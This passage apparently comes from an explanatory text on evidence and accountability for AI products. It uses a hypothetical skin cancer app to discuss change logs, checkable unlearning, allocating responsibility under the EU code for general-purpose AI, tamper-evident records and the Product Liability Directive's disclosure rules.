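These records are most useful together. Suppose an expert in the skin cancer case runs the saved versions of the app on the man's photograph and finds that only the latest one misses the tumour. The change log shows that this version added photographs from a new supplier and that a named manager approved it. The company saw in its evaluations that the update missed more tumours on dark skin, and released it anyway. The company would then have a great deal to answer for, even though nobody has examined the model's weights. If the evaluations had shown no such problem, the expert would have to ask whether they were thorough enough.

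For unlearning, Hutson and colleagues recommend designs like sharded training because these designs make deletion easier to check. An auditor with the weights from before and after a deletion can repeat the retraining and see whether it gives the same result. This requires the developer to record the random seeds and use software that gives identical results each time. The auditor also needs reliable data records, since the weights alone can't prove deletion.

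Companies can reduce the problem of many hands by deciding in advance who will answer for a risk. Under the EU's code for general-purpose AI, providers have to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (DG CNECT, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). They also have to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. An investigator who can't find the cause of a failure then at least knows whom to question.

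Developers keep most of these records themselves, so they can leave out or alter whatever would embarrass them. Filing a cryptographic fingerprint of each record with an outside body would make later changes detectable, though it wouldn't show that the original record was accurate. The records also need to last, because the right to compensation under the Product Liability Directive normally expires only after ten years, by which time a company may have replaced the model many times.

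The Directive's disclosure rule is weak here because a court can order a company to hand over only evidence it has. A developer who never tested the app on dark skin has no bad results to disclose. The injured man could still rely on the presumption for technically complex cases, but he would first have to show that a defect was likely, without the test results that would have helped him. Duties to test and keep records remove the developer's advantage in not testing, since a developer who breaches them is at fault for the breach.
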